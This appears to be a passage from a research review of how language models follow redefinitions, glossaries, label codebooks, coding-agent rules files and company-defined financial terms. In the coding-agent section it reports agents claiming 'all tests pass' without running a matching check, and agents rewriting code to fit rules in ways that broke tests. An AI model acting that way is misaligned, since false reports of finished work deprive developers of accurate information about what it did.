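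Their scoring leaves little or no room for such judgement. In the Redefine task, a model cannot choose "4" and add that π normally starts with 3. Stringli and colleagues suggest that refusing a redefinition may be a strength, because a malicious user could exploit a model that accepts any redefinition, but that it also hinders flexible reasoning. They ask whether models should put factual accuracy or flexibility first. A model can avoid much of this conflict by separating what a word means from what is true of the world. It can let "π" stand for 500 in a calculation and still refuse to tell an engineer that a pipe's circumference is 500 times its diameter.

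The short items also test only part of what following a real convention requires. In case B, the model has to use "billion" for 10<sup>12</sup> throughout a report, convert figures from American sources, and leave the word unchanged in quotations. A model could answer every one-line question correctly and still stop applying the convention on page 30.

In case C, any model that can work with a π of 462 can also write that 5 mg and 50 mg tablets are equivalent. A test that checked only whether the model followed the definition would give the leaflet full marks.

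## Experiments in which the definition is contradicted or missing

The tests in the previous section mostly put a definition right before the question that depended on it. In real documents, other text comes in between, and some of it uses the defined word in its ordinary sense. A model may also see only a few pages of a contract that defines its terms elsewhere. Models that almost perfectly follow a definition they have just read can do much worse in these conditions, often without any sign that something is wrong.

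### How one sentence can undo a redefinition

In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) tested the effect of a single sentence placed between a definition and its use. They paired 30 common English words in every possible order, which gave 870 redefinitions, such as "letter means mouse". They told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, to interpret the first word as if it were the second. Then they gave the model an unfinished sentence and recorded how likely it was to continue with each of the two words.

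The expected next word in "The cat chased the tiny gray ..." is "mouse". Without a redefinition, the model gave the expected word a probability of 18% and the other word in the pair, such as "letter", 0%, averaged over all the pairs. When the prompt redefined the other word as the expected one (for example, "letter" as "mouse"), the other word's average probability rose to 59% and the expected word's fell to 2%.

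The researchers then inserted either "The mouse eats crumbs", which is ordinary English, or "The letter eats crumbs", which puts "letter" where a reader expects "mouse". Neither sentence had much effect without a redefinition. After a redefinition, the effect depended on how the sentence related to the instruction:

| Relation | Instruction | Later sentence | Effect of the redefinition |
|---|---|---|---|
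| Reinforcing | letter means mouse | The letter eats crumbs | preserved |
| Contradicting | mouse means letter | The letter eats crumbs | reversed |
| Competing | letter means mouse | The mouse eats crumbs | reversed |
| Compatible | mouse means letter | The mouse eats crumbs | weakened |

A reinforcing sentence uses "letter" for the animal, as the instruction does. A contradicting sentence makes the opposite swap. When the instruction says to read "mouse" as "letter" but the sentence uses "letter" for a mouse, the model's preference flips from "mouse" to "letter". A competing sentence uses the animal's usual name after the instruction has given it a new one, and the model goes back to the usual name. A compatible sentence shows only that "mouse" still has its ordinary meaning, without showing what to call a letter. The model then becomes less likely to write "mouse" for a letter, but still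 prefers it.

Material that users paste into a prompt often contains sentences like these. In case B, the user wants "billion" where most English speakers would write "trillion". In an American article, "a debt of 3 trillion dollars" would give the quantity its usual name, like the competing sentence, and "4 billion people" would use the redefined word in its ordinary sense, like the compatible sentence. Goworek and Dubossarsky did not test number words, so it is unclear how strongly such an article would affect an AI's use of the convention.

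A larger limitation is that the instruction covered how the model should interpret a word, but the test measured which word it wrote. Someone who has agreed to read "letter" as "mouse" can still call a mouse a mouse, so the reversal after a competing sentence is not clearly disobedience. Goworek and Dubossarsky acknowledge this mismatch. They also tested only one mid-sized model, and larger or newer models may be less affected by a competing sentence. They did try four other wordings of the instruction on 56 of the pairs, including one that applied the redefinition "for the rest of this conversation", and the pattern held.

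### Losing a convention over a long text

Repeated counterexamples can override an instruction in many other models. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) gave 13 models conversations in which the model appeared to have already disobeyed the user. For example, the user had asked for translations into Russian, but the researchers had filled in the model's earlier replies in French. They then checked which language the model used after one to 50 such replies.

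On translation and similar tasks, the models followed the user's instruction 43% of the time on average, with a range of 4% to 70% across models. Letting GPT-5.2 reason before answering raised its rate from 57% to 92%. In a simpler test, the user asked the models to answer every question with the same sentence. They kept to "The earth is round" in 33% of trials and to "The earth is flat" in 23%. Models may therefore abandon a convention somewhat more readily when it sounds false.

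The counterexamples can come from the model's own mistakes. If it writes "3 trillion" on page 5 of a report that should use "3 billion", it may copy that mistake on page 6. If a user notices the mistake, it is better to correct page 5 than to rely on an apology from the model, which would leave the mistake in the text.

Models also follow a convention less reliably as a conversation gets longer, even when nothing contradicts it. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) simulated 50-turn conversations in which the user set one requirement at the start, such as a word limit, and then asked everyday questions. Between the first turn and the last, accuracy fell by 26% on average across 11 models, and by up to 12% for the best of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The average fall was 38% when the user set three requirements at once and 63% when the user added them one at a time. A glossary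 that grows during a long job may therefore be harder for a model to follow than one given all at once.

Forgetting doesn't explain most of these failures. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, copied each conversation at the same point, then had the user ask for the next task in one copy and ask the model to restate the rule it was supposed to be following in the other. In 88.6% of the failures, the model could still restate the rule it had broken. The seven models completed the task and kept the rule between 62.4% and 100% of the time. The average was 90.9% at the third turn and 90.0% at the twelfth, so models don't necessarily become less likely to follow a convention over a conversation of moderate length.

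Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, found the same gap in research proposals. When repeatedly asked to make a proposal more novel or add a component, models broke or stretched the brief's constraints, though they could still restate them almost perfectly. AI judges disagreed about how often this happened. For GPT-5.4, one found it in 7.9% of the runs and another in 42.1%. Asking a model whether it remembers a convention is therefore a poor check, and the user would learn more by checking a few figures from late in the report.

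Distance from the definition need not be a problem for the strongest models. *MWE-ECL* (He, Villavicencio and colleagues, 2026) gave models a description of a warehouse that stores beans, followed by up to about 128,000 tokens (word fragments) of irrelevant text and then the sentence "Riley spilled the beans". The models had to decide whether Riley had dropped some beans or revealed a secret. Three of the eight models made no mistakes at any distance. When DeepSeek V4 Pro's default reading was wrong, however, it identified the earlier scene 99% of the time but changed its reading only 81% of the time.

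### When the definition is out of sight

Wu and Xiao studied what happens when a model never sees the definition. They first used the Redefine task to check that their models could follow a stated definition. GPT-5.6 Terra did so on 95.0% of the items and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 63.0%, compared with 99.8% for GPT-6 Astra. They then asked the models about terms that a document defines in its own way, without showing them the definitions.

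One of their examples is a distribution agreement that defines "Trademarks" as the names listed in an appendix, Exhibit A. Another clause requires the distributor to report any unauthorised use of the Trademarks. If the distributor comes across another company's name that is confusingly similar to a listed one but is not in Exhibit A, does it have to report it?

- In the ordinary sense, a trademark is any protected brand name, so the clause seems to cover the new name and the answer is yes.
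- Under the definition, the clause means "report any unauthorised use of the names in Exhibit A". The new name is not one of them, so the answer is no.

GPT-5.6 Terra answered correctly only when given the definition. The capital letter in "Trademarks" suggests that a definition exists, but nothing in the clause shows that the definition is narrow.

Wu and Xiao invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group to find out which words models get wrong most often. The vocabularies contained common words with new meanings, made-up words, and words with their usual meanings. The table shows how often two models chose a wrong answer from four options when they had no definitions.

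| Kind of word | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Redefined common words | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Invented words | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Words with their usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% |

Both models did worse on familiar words with new meanings than on invented words. An invented word has no usual meaning to mislead the model, so the model can infer its meaning from the surrounding text. GPT-6 Astra's results also show that following a definition and interpreting a word without one are separate abilities, since it almost always applied the definitions it was given.

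Definitions often go missing in retrieval, where software selects passages for a model to read. In Wu and Xiao's contract experiments, the selected passages included the relevant definition only 29% to 44% of the time. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) describes how, in legal search, even a passage that contains a whole article of a law can omit definitions and exceptions found in other articles. A chat can also lose a definition if the software drops the oldest messages once the conversation grows too long for the model to read.

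### Why confidence gives little warning

If models hesitated when they lacked a definition, software could look for one whenever a model seemed unsure. Wu and Xiao tested this idea on DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had wrongly answered 229 of 761 questions about the invented vocabularies. They asked it each question ten more times, with some randomness in its answers. In 93 of the 229 cases (41%), it gave the same wrong answer all ten times. Taking the most common of the ten answers still left 62% of the original errors, and 65% of the original errors on redefined common words.

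They also asked the model how confident it was. Given one wrong and one correct answer chosen at random, a good confidence score would nearly always be lower for the wrong one, and a useless score would be lower for it half the time. For redefined common words, stated confidence identified the wrong answer 46% of the time, and disagreement among the ten answers identified it 56% of the time. For invented words, stated confidence identified it 72% of the time, probably because an unknown word is easier to recognise as a problem than a familiar word with an unknown meaning.

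Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe AI that reports its own confidence, did somewhat better. Its confidence picked out the wrong answer 64% of the time without definitions and 82% of the time with short explanations from the source. Confidence may therefore be more useful for catching mistakes in applying a definition than for detecting a missing one.

Repeated sampling is better at detecting some other kinds of error. On ordinary factual and arithmetic questions, *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) found that disagreement between answers exposed errors better than stated confidence, which averaged about 99%. A model guessing a date may give a different one each time, but a model that relies on the usual meaning of "Trademarks" has a reason to give the same answer each time.

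Agreement can mislead in other settings too. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong on 28% of the questions from a hard multiple-choice test in every researcher's runs, although some of its consistency came from favoring certain answer positions. More reasoning may make agreement even more misleading. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared the same models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on.

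### How much the definition repairs

Supplying the source's definitions fixed most errors in the invented vocabularies, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy rose from 69.9% to 96.6%. When Wu and Xiao instead had the model explain each term from its general knowledge before answering, accuracy reached only 70.8%, because the explanations fixed 86 errors but made 79 correct answers wrong.

Part of the improvement could have come from matching words, since the correct option often resembled the definition. But on 180 questions without this resemblance, the source definition still raised accuracy from 61.7% to 91.1%, while the model's own explanations lowered it to 54.4%.

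Real contracts proved harder. GPT-5.6 Terra answered 1,500 questions about commercial contracts, first without and then with the wording of the relevant definitions. Its accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.840:

- Without the definitions, it got 320 questions wrong.
- The definitions fixed 163 of these errors and left 157.
- They also spoiled 83 answers that had been correct, so the net gain was 80 questions.

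Wu and Xiao deliberately included many difficult questions in this sample. They estimate that, without definitions, GPT-5.6 Terra would get 13.2% of their full collection wrong, compared with 21.3% of the sample.

A definition may not be enough because it refers to something else. The answer to one question depended on an exhibit that someone had removed from the published contract. Wu and Xiao had a model label the causes of the 157 remaining errors. It attributed 53 to the usual meaning overriding the definition, 35 to missing links to other information, 15 to inadequate definitions and 39 to faults in the questions themselves. Wu and Xiao consider these labels inconclusive. On a separate set of 671 questions they built around the definitions, the original contract wording raised accuracy from 77.2% to 98.2%. How much a definition helps in such tests therefore depends a good deal on how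 the questions are written.

The answer keys are the study's main weakness, because models wrote them along with most of the questions. When two models checked 20 of the contract questions, both supported the key on only 13. One of the researchers then reviewed 27 questions from all the sets, chosen mainly because the two models had disagreed about them, and rejected 14 as invalid or unsupported by the available text. According to one key, an action was required, but the contract only allowed it.

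Removing the 14 questions barely changed the main results, but nobody has reviewed most of the others. Even the Trademarks answer is debatable. A confusingly similar name can infringe a trademark that is on the list, and a careful distributor might report it for that reason, so some of the 83 "spoiled" answers may have been right. The errors on redefined words in the invented vocabularies are better evidence, because both models agreed with the answer key on 18 of the 20 questions they checked from that set.

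### Keeping a definition in force

The simplest precaution is to repeat the convention close to where the model needs it. According to *Instruction Capacity* (2026), repeating an instruction at the end of a prompt often restores compliance to between 90% and 100%. Zhu and Yuan improved results by up to 24.4 percentage points with a method that restates the rules in force. However, reminders helped only some of the models in Kruthof's experiment.

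Translation software can repeat a convention automatically. The system in *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) divides a document into pieces of about 500 words and gives the model each piece with only the glossary entries whose source terms occur in it. In case A, the entry for "Schraube" would accompany every piece that contains the word, without hundreds of irrelevant entries.

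The same filter could fail in case B. If it searched for "billion", it would skip a passage that says "3 trillion", which the model has to rewrite as "3 billion". A convention for expressing a quantity has to accompany every passage that might contain the quantity, whatever term is used for it.

The definition should also keep its original wording. In an exploratory test on the jargon of Reddit communities, entries from the communities' own glossaries raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's accuracy from 65.7% to 93.2%. Model-written paraphrases raised it only to 79.0%, and made 58 correct answers wrong, compared with nine for the original entries. The comparison somewhat favours the original entries, because the model that wrote the questions had seen them.

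Wu and Xiao recommend storing a definition with its source, its scope and links to any clauses or exhibits it mentions. Stating the scope matters for the same reason courts check which section a definition covers. Glossaries can lead a model to apply special meanings to words used in their ordinary sense, and in Wu and Xiao's tests, wording that limited the scope reduced some of these problems. For case B, a usable note would be: "In our own text in this report, 'billion' means 10<sup>12</sup>. Leave quotations unchanged. Source: the client's style guide, page 4." Anyone who doubts the rule can then look it up, and a model given only one chapter still has a statement of where the rule applies.

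Someone other than the model should make sure that the definition is there. For a contract, software can find every capitalised term in a clause and attach its definition before the model reads the clause. Wu and Xiao did not test models that could search the whole document or ask a question, as many current systems can. Such a model might do better if instructed to look up every capitalised term. An ordinary word like "billion" has no capital letter to prompt a search, so a user who has redefined it should put the definition in the report rather than leave it in an old chat message.

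## Experiments with glossaries, label definitions and project rules

Many users give a model a glossary, a set of label definitions or a project's coding rules, while few will ask it to treat π as 462. In recent tests, the best translation systems used the glossary's term about 95% of the time or more, while coding agents followed between half and two thirds of their projects' written rules. Most of these scores only count matches with the convention. They don't measure whether the convention suited the passage, or whether the model told the user when it departed from it.

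### How the WMT tasks score terminology

The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has run a terminology competition four times since 2021. In the 2025 and 2026 rounds, each system translated the texts under three conditions:

- with no term list
- with a "proper" list of specialist terms and their required translations
- with a "random" list of words drawn from the text and their translations

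For one English text about engines, the proper list translates "camshaft" into Polish as "wał rozrządu", and the random list translates "entire" as "cały". WMT (2026) includes the random list for comparison. If a system improves as much with the random list as with the proper one, the specialist terms did not cause the improvement.

The main score is term accuracy:

term accuracy = (listed terms translated as required) ÷ (listed terms in the source text)

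The required term may need a different ending in the translation than in the glossary. WMT's sample has "wału rozrządu" where Polish grammar calls for the genitive. Scoring software therefore often reduces words to their dictionary forms before comparing them.

For overall quality, WMT uses several automatic measures. One of them, chrF, compares short sequences of characters in the output with those in a human translation. If *P* is the share of the output's sequences that also occur in the human version, and *R* is the share of the human version's sequences that occur in the output, then the usual formula is

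chrF = 5*PR* ÷ (4*P* + *R*)

which gives *R* more weight and is normally multiplied by 100. WMT combines quality and term accuracy by looking for systems that no competitor beats on one measure without losing on the other.

*SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* reports that the two top-ranked systems in the 2025 sentence-level track, from English into German, Spanish and Russian, reached term accuracies of 99.1% and 98.2%. Small general-purpose models did much worse. In *Lingua Custodi's participation at the WMT 2025 Terminology shared task* (2025), two models with 4 billion parameters scored about 40% to 55% with the proper list and between 77% and 96% with the random list.

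The random list consists mostly of everyday words, and a model without the list would still translate many of them as required, so the models probably did not rely on it more heavily. The SalamandraTA researchers measured this overlap in their own training data and found that an earlier version of their model had already produced every required term in 47.5% of the examples without a glossary. When they trained only on the remaining examples, where the glossary contradicted the model's own translation, term accuracy reached 89.9%, compared with 78.7% for the same amount of training on the examples it had already translated as required.

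The 2026 round used documents of about 2,000 words and one glossary for a whole collection of them. The best of the 22 entries had an average term accuracy of 95.7%, against 96.4% for the human translation. On the English–Polish texts, the human translation scored 93.6%, and five of the eight leading systems beat it. The system with the highest Polish term accuracy, 97.2%, had the lowest quality score of those eight. Human translators sometimes have a reason not to use the listed term, so a system that uses it more often has not necessarily translated better.

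### Whether enforcing terms costs quality

Early systems forced required terms into a translation while producing it, which made translation slower and less fluent, according to *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task*. Commercial translation services later let customers upload a glossary. Two studies, from 2020 and 2021, concluded that companies should filter glossaries written for human translators before using them this way. Afara, Scansani and Dugast (2022), in *Investigating automatic and manual filtering methods to produce MT-ready glossaries*, tested that advice on two services. The entries they considered unsuitable included some like "Screw / Dowel / Nut", which a human reads as a choice between alternatives.

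The table gives the results for one of the services. The edit rate measures how much the output would have to change to match the human translation, so lower is better.

| Text | Glossary | Term accuracy | Edit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical devices, German to English | none | 79.8% | 26.7% |
| | complete | 96.7% | 29.7% |
| | checked by a linguist | 96.6% | 28.7% |
| Sportswear, English to French | none | 37.4% | 60.5% |
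| | complete | 70.2% | 58.1% |
| | checked by a linguist | 71.0% | 58.9% |

The glossary made translations of the electrical texts worse, probably because most of the terms were already in the service's vocabulary and the glossary forced a single translation on words that need several. It improved translations of the sportswear texts, whose terms were mostly new to the service. Checking the entries by hand recovered a third of the loss for the electrical texts and slightly reduced the gain for sportswear. The best sportswear result came from using only the entries that the company's earlier translations had followed at least 40% of the time. A company could therefore use an unfiltered glossary at some risk, and filtering it brought only modest gains.

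Newer systems often gain term accuracy without losing quality. In the SalamandraTA experiment, training on the harder examples left chrF slightly higher than training on the easy ones. In *GLOSS-MT*, Owusu, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained translation models to accept entries from a dictionary of English and Twi, a language of Ghana. On Bible passages, the dictionary raised chrF by 0.3 to 5.0 points for the three models they tested, but on another set of texts it lowered chrF by 1.7 to 5.6 points.

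These changes are hard to interpret because chrF measures how closely a translation matches one particular human translation. Only 35.9% of the dictionary's terms appeared in the human version of the Bible passages. A system that uses a glossary term as instructed can therefore lose points when the human translator chose a different word.

Following a glossary sometimes does make a translation worse. The Polish glossary in the 2026 WMT round gives "klapa bagażnika" for both "boot lid" and "trunk lid", so a translation of "both the boot lid and the trunk lid" has to name the same part twice. An automatic quality measure gave a higher score to a version that varied the second name, but that version loses a point in term accuracy. *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (2026), which covers a similar competition for English and Turkish, also found that rigid systems for looking up terms often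 disrupted fluency.

A glossary can remove variation that good writers use deliberately. *Improving Term Evaluation in Machine Translation* (Dahan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with human translators on translating English research papers and conference talks into French. The human translation of the papers matched a specialist glossary 81.5% of the time, while the models, with the glossary in their prompts, matched it between 85.4% and 88.8% of the time. In one sentence, the human translator translated "reported speech" in two correct ways, which a consistency score would count as a fault.

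Dahan and colleagues also checked whether variation in the English survived in the French, for example whether an acronym remained an acronym. With the glossary, all four models preserved this variation less often in the papers. The researchers write that the decline was general, but in their figures for the talks, two models preserved it less often and two more often.

Dahan and colleagues note that when a glossary fixes a term for reasons of trademark, safety or usability, any departure is an error. Other glossaries only offer guidance. Term accuracy does not distinguish between the two, so a user who cares about the difference has to state which kind of glossary they are supplying.

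### Terms that do not fit the sentence

*Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits* (2025) reproduces a term dictionary in which "transfer" has 27 German equivalents, including "Versetzung" for moving an employee to another post and "Warenbewegung" for a movement of goods. If a glossary listed only one of them, the model would have to notice the many sentences where that translation was wrong.

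Wu, Court and Elsner (2026), in *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, tested whether models notice a misfit of this kind. They gave new English meanings to 150 familiar Mandarin nouns, telling models, for instance, that the word for "programmer" means "apple". Nine models then translated sentences that suited either the new meaning, such as a sentence about ripeness, or the usual meaning, such as a sentence about employment. In a second version of the prompts, they changed "means" to "may mean". The table shows how often the models used the new meaning.

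| Wording of the entry | Sentence suits the new meaning | Sentence suits the usual meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "means" | 85.9% | 64.3% |
| "may mean" | 75.3% | 39.4% |

Under the firm wording, the models still produced something like "the company hired an apple" in most of the sentences about employment. The tentative wording, "may mean", reduced these errors much more than it reduced correct uses of the entry. If a translation applies only sometimes, writing "may mean" in the glossary is an easy way to let the model use the rest of the sentence to decide whether it fits.

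Some of the odd translations were correct, because one version of the prompt included an instruction to use the entry even if it conflicted with standard Mandarin. In that version, "apple" was the right answer even when it made the sentence strange. Another version had only the dictionary entry, with no instruction about sentences it didn't fit, and the models used the entry 82% of the time.

The researchers also told the models to ignore the new meanings, but seven of the nine still used them in more than half of their translations. Reasoning before answering reduced GPT-5.5's use of the unwanted meaning from 29% to zero, and it used the new meaning in more than 99% of cases under the other instructions. Two Qwen models did worse with reasoning, using the new meaning almost every time, whatever the instruction. Wu and colleagues advise leaving an unsuitable entry out of the prompt rather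 than telling the model to disregard it.

In the English–Twi study, Owusu and colleagues ran a harsher version of this test, replacing the translation of every dictionary phrase in a text with a Twi term for something else. Their three trained models wrote 97%, 95% and 70% of the wrong terms, and only about 2% of the original terms remained. The researchers considered this a success because it showed that someone can change the output by editing the dictionary. It also means that a mistaken entry will usually appear in the translation. The smallest model had the lowest score, and the researchers suggest that small models are more likely to drop a term when it is wrong in context. If so, the model scored lower partly because it resisted terms that made no sense.

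Capable general models are also vulnerable to bad reference material. *Exposing the Cracks* (2025) found that noise in the supplied context significantly affected Claude Sonnet 4's translations of idioms.

### Whether models read label definitions

Researchers who sort large numbers of texts usually write a codebook, which defines each label. Suppose a codebook counts an event as a "protest" only if at least 50 people take part. A model that ignores this rule and uses the ordinary meaning will still label most news reports correctly. If the two meanings agree on 950 of 1,000 reports, it can score 95%. A model that follows the definition but makes 50 unrelated mistakes would get the same score.

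Researchers find out which happened by changing the definitions and keeping the label names. In a swap, "protest" gets the definition of "riot" and vice versa. A model that follows the definitions should then label a peaceful march "riot", while one that relies on the names will keep labeling it "protest". Only texts that the model handled correctly before the change should count, as in Farajidizaji and Raina's experiments.

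*Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula et al., 2025) compared expert-written, model-written, altered and swapped definitions. Definitions could improve models' accuracy and the explanations they gave for their labels, but models did not use them reliably. On general tasks, models often relied on their own understanding of the label instead. Definitions helped more in specialist fields, probably because models have a weaker idea of what specialist labels mean.

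Swapping two labels' definitions is an extreme test, since a careful human coder who saw the definition of "riot" under "protest" would suspect a clerical error and ask. A model that keeps the usual labels might be reacting to the apparent mistake, though if it says nothing, it has still silently overridden the codebook. A smaller change, such as raising the minimum size of a protest from 50 people to 100, doesn't look like a mistake. It changes the right answer only for events with 50 to 99 people, so researchers can collect reports of those events and score them separately.

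Very few studies test both whether a model can follow a strange definition and whether it notices a bad one. Fonseca and Cohen (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Follow Concept Annotation Guidelines?*, tested both, using sentences from scientific and financial texts. True definitions consistently helped. Only models with at least 70 billion parameters could work with false ones, and their ability was limited. Only commercial models such as GPT-3.5 recognised guidelines that made no sense. These models are now several generations old, but the study shows that following definitions and recognising nonsense are separate abilities. A model that can apply a user's codebook exactly may still miss that the user pasted the wrong page into the prompt.

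*Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) evaluates language models as tools for measuring political concepts, using three codebooks and restructured versions of them. If a model applied the everyday meaning of "protest" instead of the codebook's, without any indication, its annual count would measure something other than what the political scientist intended. The count would still look plausible because the two meanings are close.

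### Project rules for coding agents

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to read, change and run the code in a software project. Many projects give agents their rules in a text file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found rules about code conventions and quality in 74.4% of the instruction sets it examined. A developer without additional checking tools may never notice when an agent misses a rule, according to *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026).

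*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compared code changes made by three agents with the rules of the projects concerned. The average compliance rates were:

- 66.0% for Copilot
- 52.2% for Claude Code
- 51.2% for OpenAI Codex

The agents worked on different projects with different rules, so Copilot's lead may not mean that it is better at following rules. The true rates are probably lower for all three, because most of the automatic checks were lenient. Agents tended to follow a rule consistently or ignore it altogether, so a rate of 52% does not mean that an agent followed each rule about half the time. They did better on conventions for the code itself than on rules about testing and procedure.

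*Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026), a controlled experiment, found that a rule's wording greatly affects how often some models follow it. The experiment gave Claude Code a rule requiring a certain comment directly under the first line of every Python function the agent added or changed. The rule was written in four styles: as a prescription, with an explanation, as a condition and as a prohibition. A session counted as compliant only if every such function had the comment. Across the four styles, compliance ranged from 64.2% to 78.0% with Opus 5 and from 17.3% to 71.6% with the smaller Sonnet 5.

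A rule about comments doesn't conflict with any fact or harm anyone, so these failures are hard to excuse as good judgement. Some may come from the length of the task. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites a study of 1,650 Claude Code sessions in which the odds of compliance fell as the agent wrote more functions, which resembles the decline over long conversations. Other failures happen because the agent never reads the rule. In another study the paper cites, agents that received no reminder opened the project's policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. Some of the agents also wrote "all tests pass" without having run a matching check.

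Software can enforce many project rules without relying on the model. ContextCov turns written rules into automatic checks. Compliance reached 88.3% with these checks, compared with 67.0% when the same rules were only in the prompt. The checks can catch a missing comment or a misnamed variable, but they are less suitable for a rule with unstated exceptions because they will enforce the rule in those cases too.

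Following a project rule can also break a program. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* describes earlier experiments in which Codex rewrote existing code to match the rules file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those 20. For example, if a rules file requires underscores in function names but the rest of the program calls a function "getUser", renaming only the function's definition would raise a compliance score but break every call to the function. The paper also reports, from earlier work, that adding one sentence raised the share of agents' choices that followed the existing code from 4.2% to 91.4%, so the agents could easily respect that code once they were told which source had priority.

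### Five translations of one manual

A model with high compliance may therefore be following the convention without checking whether it fits, while low compliance may come from silent overrides, reasonable exceptions or plain errors. Suppose the German manual in case A uses the word "Schraube" 60 times, 48 times for a screw and 12 times for a bolt with a nut. The glossary requires "screw" throughout. The table gives the term accuracy of five possible translations.

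| What the model does | Term accuracy |
|---|---|
| Writes "screw" 60 times and says nothing | 100% |
| Writes "screw" 60 times and lists the 12 doubtful places for the firm | 100% |
| Writes "bolt" for the 12 bolts and tells the firm | 80% |
| Writes "bolt" for the 12 bolts and says nothing | 80% |
| Writes "bolt" for 12 of the screws and "screw" for everything else | 80% |

The model that flags the problem scores no better than the one that overlooks it, and the model that gets 24 parts wrong scores the same as the two that get every part right. The more lenient measure in *North Small Translate* (2026) would separate the models even less. It counts a glossary entry as a success if the source term occurs in the text and the required translation occurs in the output. If the whole manual counts as one text, all five translations succeed on "Schraube", since each contains "screw" at least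 once.

Scoring the screws and the bolts separately would reveal the flaw in the fifth translation, which uses "screw" for only 36 of the 48 screws. But someone must first decide whether each place in the text refers to a screw or a bolt. *TermJudge* (2026) uses a language model for this. The model judges every translated term in context, even when it matches the rendering used earlier in the document. One of the error labels covers real technical terms that name a neighbouring concept, such as the French for "earthquake" where the text means a "tremor".

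A model that had never seen the glossary might also have produced the fourth translation. Running the model again without the glossary, as WMT does, would show which word it normally uses. Changing the entry to an unusual but acceptable word, such as "fastener", would then show whether the glossary affects the translation at all. If "fastener" appears in the 48 places and "bolt" remains in the 12, the model is following the entry and making exceptions.

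An evaluator can tell the first translation from the second, or the third from the fourth, only by reading what the model told the firm. Term accuracy measures only the translated text, so a test that uses it alone gives a model no credit for speaking up. The evaluator also needs to know why the firm chose "screw", since a firm that has to match its parts catalogue will prefer the second translation to the third.

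## Where following a convention does harm, and where ignoring one does

A model can follow a convention perfectly and still do harm. Sometimes telling readers about the convention prevents the harm. When readers would still misunderstand the text, the model should use different words or decline. Ignoring a convention can also do harm. In 1999, NASA lost a spacecraft because a file was in the wrong units.

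### Company figures with familiar names

Most publicly traded American companies report their results under shared rules called generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). Many also publish figures they define themselves, such as "Adjusted EBITDA". EBITDA stands for earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation, and "adjusted" means the company has changed the formula, usually by leaving out further costs. These definitions are stipulated conventions, and investors, as outside readers, may take the words in their usual sense.

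The law allows such figures unless they are misleading. In the SEC's *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2021), the agency's staff ask for both a clear description and an appropriate label, so a good footnote does not excuse a bad name. They treat these labels as violations:

- "net revenue" for revenue minus certain expenses
- "gross profit" or "sales" for a figure that the company calculates differently from the GAAP figure of the same name
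- "pro forma" for a figure that does not follow the official method for pro forma statements

Similarly, a company that departs from the standard formula for EBITDA should give the result a different name. "Adjusted EBITDA" is acceptable because the extra word signals that readers should look for the definition.

The company must also publish a reconciliation, a calculation that leads from the closest GAAP figure to its own. For EBITDA, the closest figure is net income or net loss. With invented numbers, a reconciliation might look like this:

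| Item | $ million |
|---|---|
| Net loss under GAAP | −20 |
| Add interest | 12 |
| Add taxes | 3 |
| Add depreciation and amortisation | 25 |
| EBITDA | 20 |
| Add restructuring costs | 15 |
| Adjusted EBITDA | 35 |

Investors can now see how a $20 million loss became a positive figure of $35 million, and can subtract the restructuring costs again if they expect more of them. The net loss must be at least as prominent as the company's own figure. Deloitte's *Non-GAAP Financial Measures and Key Metrics* reproduces a comment in which SEC staff asked a company that had discussed Adjusted EBITDA before its net loss to reverse the order.

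The same remedy works in case B. The report could say "3 billion (3 × 10<sup>12</sup>, which most English speakers call 3 trillion)" where "billion" first appears and in any table people are likely to copy.

"Free cash flow" usually means the cash from a company's operations minus its capital expenditure, but it has no uniform definition. SEC staff accept the name if the company describes the calculation and provides a reconciliation. They also warn companies not to imply that all of this money is available to spend freely, because some of it may have to go on debt payments. The budgeting app's "savings" label gives the same false impression.

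The SEC staff think a financial measure can mislead investors so badly that even extensive, detailed disclosure would not correct it. They also warn that leaving out the normal, recurring cash costs of running the business may make a measure misleading. An airline that reported its profit before fuel costs could explain the omission in full and still leave investors with a poor idea of whether its flights make money.

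An otherwise unacceptable figure may be useful for a narrower purpose. Suppose a loan agreement defines "Adjusted EBITDA" in a way that the rules would normally prohibit. The company may still have to publish the figure, because investors need to know whether it is meeting the terms of the loan. For that purpose, the agreement's definition is the right one, just as "equivalent" was a sensible label in the wholesaler's tally of packs sold.

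A model drafting a results announcement can usually keep the company's figure, give it a distinctive name and add a reconciliation to the standard accounting figure. If the user insists on "net revenue" for revenue minus delivery costs, the model should decline to use that label there and suggest "revenue after delivery costs". Managers who know the formula can still use "net revenue" in their own spreadsheets.

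### Notation that people misread

A definition cannot help readers who misread the symbol itself. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices collects reports of medication errors in the United States. Its *List of Error-Prone Abbreviations, Symbols, and Dose Designations* (2024) contains notation that people in these reports misinterpreted, with harmful or potentially harmful results. The table shows a few of the entries.

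| Notation | Intended meaning | Misreading | Safer form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4U | 4 units | 40 | 4 units |
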